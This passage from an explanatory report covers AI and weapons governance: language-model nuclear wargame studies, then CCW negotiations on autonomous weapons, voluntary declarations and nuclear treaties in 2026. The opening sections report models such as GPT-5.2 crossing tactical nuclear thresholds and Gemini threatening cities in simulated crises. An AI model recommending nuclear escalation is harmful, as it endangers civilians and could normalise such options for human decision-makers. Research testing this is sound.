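GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It almost never chose nuclear use in Jensen's questions, crossed Payne's tactical threshold in every game with a deadline, and launched in every English run of Touchent's game. These rates are not directly comparable, because each of Payne's games gave a model many chances to escalate. But they make it hard to say whether GPT-5.2 respects the nuclear taboo without specifying the task.

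The answers also varied when only the order of the options changed. Jensen's team asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of escalation cases. In 24%, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Even if a model recommended nuclear use only 1.9% of the time, the chance of at least one such recommendation in 50 independent consultations would be 1 − 0.981⁵⁰, or about 62%. In practice, these recommendations would probably cluster in particular kinds of crisis, so the risk could be much lower in most situations and higher in a few.

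The arms control questions offered only two choices, to cooperate or not, and GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate in about 70% of their answers. When the researchers added a "none of the above" option to a sample of these questions, the models chose it 14 of 24 times, and all 14 answers proposed cooperating on conditions. That looks more like a preference for reciprocal limits than a rejection of limits, though the sample is small.

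Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts, so their results don't show whether people would have been more restrained. Lamparth and colleagues did compare language models with national security experts, in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive, but the simulation had no nuclear options. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested in these studies, and a military would add its own instructions, documents and software to any model it used. Tests of an ordinary model therefore cannot establish how a deployed military system would behave.

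### Whether a machine adviser inherits the taboo

Unlike a leader, a language model has no allies or career to lose if it breaks the nuclear taboo, so any reluctance it shows has to come from its training or its instructions, which can conflict. Payne notes that models learn from Cold War strategic writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. His models seemed to treat all-out war, rather than the first use of a nuclear weapon, as the limit.

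Training may still preserve part of the norm. When GPT-5.2 proposed tactical strikes just before a deadline, it tried to limit them to military targets and avoid cities, but Gemini threatened to attack the other side's population centres. Touchent suggests that the memory of nuclear war is more present in Japanese because the language has many everyday words for people and objects that survived the atomic bombs. This could explain why the models showed more restraint when reasoning in Japanese, but it is speculative because none of them mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

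The pledges of human control would still allow staff to ask a model for options in a crisis and, if it recommended a nuclear threat, pass that option to the president alongside the conventional choices. The president could reject it, but might also come to see such threats as more normal. The same model might recommend something else if the staff asked again.

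## Which rules governments will accept now

As of the end of 2026, most governments say they would accept binding rules on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia would not, and any state can block an agreement in the main forum for the talks. No nuclear-armed state accepted a new binding limit on its nuclear weapons in 2026.

### Thirteen years of talks

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention is a framework, and its five protocols contain the rules on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want a sixth protocol.

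The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decided in 2013 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and the parties then created a Group of Governmental Experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records the group's work. Guiding principles adopted in 2019 affirm that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. In 2023 the group concluded that states should limit what an autonomous weapon can attack, for how long and over how wide an area. It also concluded that states must not deploy one that cannot comply with international law, but this added little because the law already forbids that.

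Later in 2023 the parties gave the group its first three-year mandate and asked it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, as the chair explains in the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The mandate was to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025). The experts could therefore draft parts of a possible agreement but had no authority to negotiate one.

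The chair proposed a draft in 2024 and revised it during the talks. At consultations in January 2026, some participants complained that it no longer included agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The group adopted its report in September, after what the chair called a "demanding and often challenging" process, according to a UN transcript. By then the United States and Russia had deleted or weakened several widely supported provisions, writes Magnus Løvold, a journalist who favours a treaty, in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). The draft already lacked the ban on targeting people that the Red Cross wanted.

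### How many states want a treaty?

The UN General Assembly passed resolutions supporting action on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3 in 2024 and by 164 to 6 in 2025. The United States voted for the first and, after a change of government, against the second, so its position could change again.

On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. The first four have nuclear weapons, and Belarus hosts Russian ones.

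These votes overstate support for a treaty. States are not bound to follow an Assembly resolution's recommendations, and an "instrument" could be a voluntary declaration. One research project counts 130 countries that support a treaty. The campaign paper *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from Stop Killer Robots, counts 98 at the November conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The counts also cover different groups of countries, because many UN members have not joined the CCW. Even the lowest figure is far higher than the number of states that openly opposed negotiations.

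Public support also looks strong. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94% of British respondents supported one. But the survey experiments on autonomous weapons suggest that some of that support would disappear if people heard that an enemy already had the weapons.

### The proposals before the November conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and had to decide what the experts would do next.

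| | Time allowed | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states led by no single power | 25 days of talks in 2027 | Draft binding protocol in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | Draft binding protocol by 2028 |
| United States | Five years | Non-binding text |
| Mandate adopted on 21 November | 2027 and 2028 | "An instrument", with its legal status undecided |

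The seven states were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Their proposal listed no prohibitions and would have had negotiators start from the elements the experts had agreed in September, so even this faster route would have begun with a weakened text.

These proposals all concerned common rules for every party, not a reciprocal bargain like New START. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, and cited its 2024 paper asking the group to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, according to Jurist. Most governments replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind.

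The Russian argument is partly right, but existing law doesn't settle how much control a person must have over a machine's choice of target, which is the main question a new protocol would decide. If a protocol only restated current duties, Russia would lose little by accepting it. Russia's resistance suggests it expects the rules to become stricter, or wants to avoid a text that others could use to judge its conduct.

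### How the mandate became weaker

Russia began the conference by blocking its agenda. The dispute was about the European Union, which attends as an observer and had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted to let observers speak only at the end of the day, and to stop them from speaking at all if any party complained that they were being political. The United States also objected to these conditions. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that two smaller CCW meetings had ended the week before without adopting their agendas.

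Once the talks got under way, a clear majority supported Schialer's proposal, and about a dozen states wanted the one-year deadline. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text then changed:

1. By Thursday evening, square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed, surrounded all the operative parts. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
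2. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly set out existing law and add rules "where appropriate". Nobody seemed sure what a framework protocol was.
3. During the night, supporters of a treaty offered an ordinary protocol, then a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions that would probably become a protocol, and then the mixture without that presumption.
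4. At about 2 a.m. the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions. It no longer promised anything binding.
5. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. both had gone, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November.

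Accounts differ on how much blame the United States deserves. Løvold holds both the United States and Russia responsible. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises a Guardian report quoting diplomats who thought Russia was deliberately wasting time while the Americans looked for wording everyone could accept. These accounts may both be true, because the United States could work constructively towards a text while wanting the text to be weak. The final changes Løvold describes were concessions to Russia, so the United States never had to decide whether to block a stronger mandate alone.

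Some American allies also preferred a non-binding agreement. The Guardian named Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, but it also reported that European and NATO states were willing to accept a new protocol. A government can hold both positions if it prefers a voluntary text but wouldn't veto a binding one.

### What the new mandate allows

The experts now have two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the parties will decide once the text is ready. The Swiss foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules.

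The new mandate is a small advance on the 2023 wording. The experts are now to write the instrument itself rather than elements of one, and they have an end date. But Russia or the United States can still block the text, its legal status, or both, and neither has promised to accept anything in 2028. If either blocks it, supporters of a treaty will have spent two more years on a draft with no legal force.

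### What the consensus rule does

By practice, the CCW adopts a decision only if no party objects. Løvold notes that many other international bodies can settle disputes by majority vote. If each of the CCW's 128 parties independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. Real governments' decisions are not independent, and most governments would rather stay silent than block a popular text alone, but the calculation still shows why a proposal can fail when nearly every party supports it.

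The rule also helps whichever side is happier with no agreement. Supporters of a protocol kept giving up parts of it because they thought a weak mandate was better than none. Russia could wait, since without an agreement it could still develop whatever it liked. The dispute over the European Union shows that a state can also block work on one subject because of a quarrel about another.

The convention's record is poor. Its last new restrictions on the use of a weapon date from 1996, and its most recent protocol, from 2003, deals with unexploded munitions left behind after a war.

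The 1996 landmine rules are nevertheless the best evidence for staying with consensus. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all refused to join the Mine Ban Treaty but joined the CCW's weaker protocol, which requires anti-personnel mines to be detectable and those scattered by aircraft or artillery to self-destruct. A protocol on autonomous weapons that set even modest rules for testing, target types and operating time could directly affect the forces likely to use most of these weapons, which a treaty among Austria, Mexico and New Zealand would not do.

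Membership does not guarantee much, however. The protocol let its parties keep laying mines, as Russia has done in Ukraine.

### A treaty without the military powers

The Mine Ban Treaty grew out of a similar disappointment. After a CCW conference failed to ban anti-personnel mines in May 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write a ban themselves and sign it by the end of 1997. They negotiated in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and they refused exceptions the United States wanted. In December 1997, 122 states signed.

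Governments wrote the 2008 ban on cluster munitions in about 15 months. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on that treaty, told the Guardian that negotiators could move as quickly on autonomous weapons, and dismissed the American five-year proposal. Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, wants Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process outside the CCW, modelled on the mine and cluster-munition bans. States could also negotiate at a conference under the General Assembly, as they did for the nuclear ban. That conference would admit countries outside the CCW, some of which could not take part in the November talks. On the last day of those talks, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair about this.

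The main advantage of this route is that states don't have to weaken the rules to satisfy a government that wants no rules. A ban on machines that target people could be clear enough for courts, parliaments and arms manufacturers to apply. States could also adopt it before their armies depend on such machines, though that opportunity may not last. Løvold cites reports of civilian deaths from autonomous weapons in Ukraine, and Brazil's delegate told the conference that armies were already using these weapons.

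The choice depends partly on how far a strict treaty would influence states that stay out. Suppose, for illustration, that its members would otherwise carry out 10% of unlawful attacks by autonomous weapons, and that the treaty prevents 90% of those, or 9% of the world total. A weak text that everyone obeyed would do better if it prevented 10% of all such attacks. But if the stigma created by the strict treaty also prevented 5% of the attacks by non-members, that would add 4.5% of the world total, making 13.5%. The history of landmines suggests that a treaty can influence outsiders, since the United States almost stopped using them, but also that the effect varies greatly from one country to another.

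Autonomous weapons may be harder to restrict by treaty than mines were in 1997, because armies already want them, while many states probably signed the mine ban without expecting to need mines. The Guardian reported that Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were open to a CCW protocol. But such a protocol would need Russia's consent, and Ukraine has much less reason to join a treaty that does not bind Russia.

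China may also be less willing to accept limits than it appears. In a 2022 paper, it proposed banning only autonomous weapons that meet all of several criteria, including that nobody can switch them off once they have started and that they kill indiscriminately. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support a binding ban under that definition and give up almost nothing.

States can pursue more than one route, as they did with landmines, which are subject to both a strict treaty that major powers rejected and a weaker protocol that they accepted. The practical difficulty is deciding when to start a separate process. If supporters start one in 2027, Russia and the United States may say that the Geneva talks have become pointless, but if supporters wait until the experts finish in 2028, more armies may have come to rely on the weapons.

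### Is the choice really a treaty or nothing?

Before the November conference, Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute objected in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* to governments framing the choice as a binding ban or nothing. He argues that officials are privately considering a much wider range of rules. They disagree about how restrictive the rules should be, whether to cover human rights and security as well as the laws of war, and whether to adopt everything at once. A political declaration or shared guidance on existing law could influence armies now and become the basis for a treaty later. He concedes that a franker discussion might reveal more disagreement as well as more common ground.

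Supporters of a treaty fear that a modest agreement would use up the political pressure for a stronger one. Stop Killer Robots told governments to reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". Whether Blanchard's argument or the campaign's is stronger depends on whether governments would build on a weak text or stop there.

The November talks give some support to each. Blanchard was right that intermediate options existed, because the drafts mixed binding and non-binding provisions. But Russia rejected those options too. It objected to the word "negotiate" whatever the legal form of the result, so more flexibility from treaty supporters would probably not have been enough.

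### The record of voluntary declarations

Voluntary declarations create no legal duties, so they should attract the military powers more easily than treaties do, and at first they did. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023.

| | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
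| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | No | No |

Fewer than half of the 85 countries that attended at A Coruña, in Spain, endorsed the text. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among those that did. The text set out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. States would share information about their national oversight where consistent with their security. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries moved ahead.

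Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the separate American declaration on military AI before it stalled.

This record weakens the argument that voluntary rules can bring in the major powers. The United States declined to endorse some non-binding principles, then told other governments in Geneva nine months later that it preferred non-binding norms. It may have disliked those particular principles or wanted to write its own, and a later administration could return to them. Still, a government that refuses a non-binding text is unlikely to accept a similar binding one.

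The declarations may be more useful among the states that endorse them. Allies that test their weapons in similar ways can share equipment more safely, even if China and Russia don't take part.

### The two nuclear treaties

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) include the five states it recognises as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Article VI obliges every party to pursue negotiations "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. The parties meet about every five years to review progress and try to agree on a final document by consensus.

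Review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) failed in 2015, 2022 and May 2026. The treaty remains in force after a failed conference, so non-nuclear states must still not acquire nuclear weapons, and Article VI, on disarmament, still applies. A successful conference would not have guaranteed disarmament. The nuclear powers joined in the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010 but have not met all of them, according to *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement to the 2026 conference from non-governmental organisations, published by the Arms Control Association.

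That statement also describes how little the five were offering. They had no disarmament negotiations under way, and all of them were modernising their forces. Nine states that must ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty before it can enter into force had still not done so. The United States had threatened to resume explosive tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, using reciprocity to justify testing rather than restraint.

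The parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They agreed on a final declaration, and agreement was probably easier because no nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined the treaty.

The treaty's membership is growing slowly, from 50 ratifications in October 2020 to 74 parties in March 2026, or fewer than five a year. Most of the 122 states that voted for the text had joined by then, so future growth will depend increasingly on countries that were less enthusiastic from the start. The treaty established clear rules quickly, as its supporters intended, but no state has yet given up a warhead under it.

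No nuclear-armed state has moved towards joining the prohibition treaty, and several have become less restrained. France announced in 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal, and China continued to expand its own. The presidents of the United States, Russia and China promised in Shenzhen to talk about nuclear risks, but they set no limits on weapons. Russia has come closest to a cap by offering to stay within the former New START limits for as long as the United States does, but it can withdraw the offer at any time.
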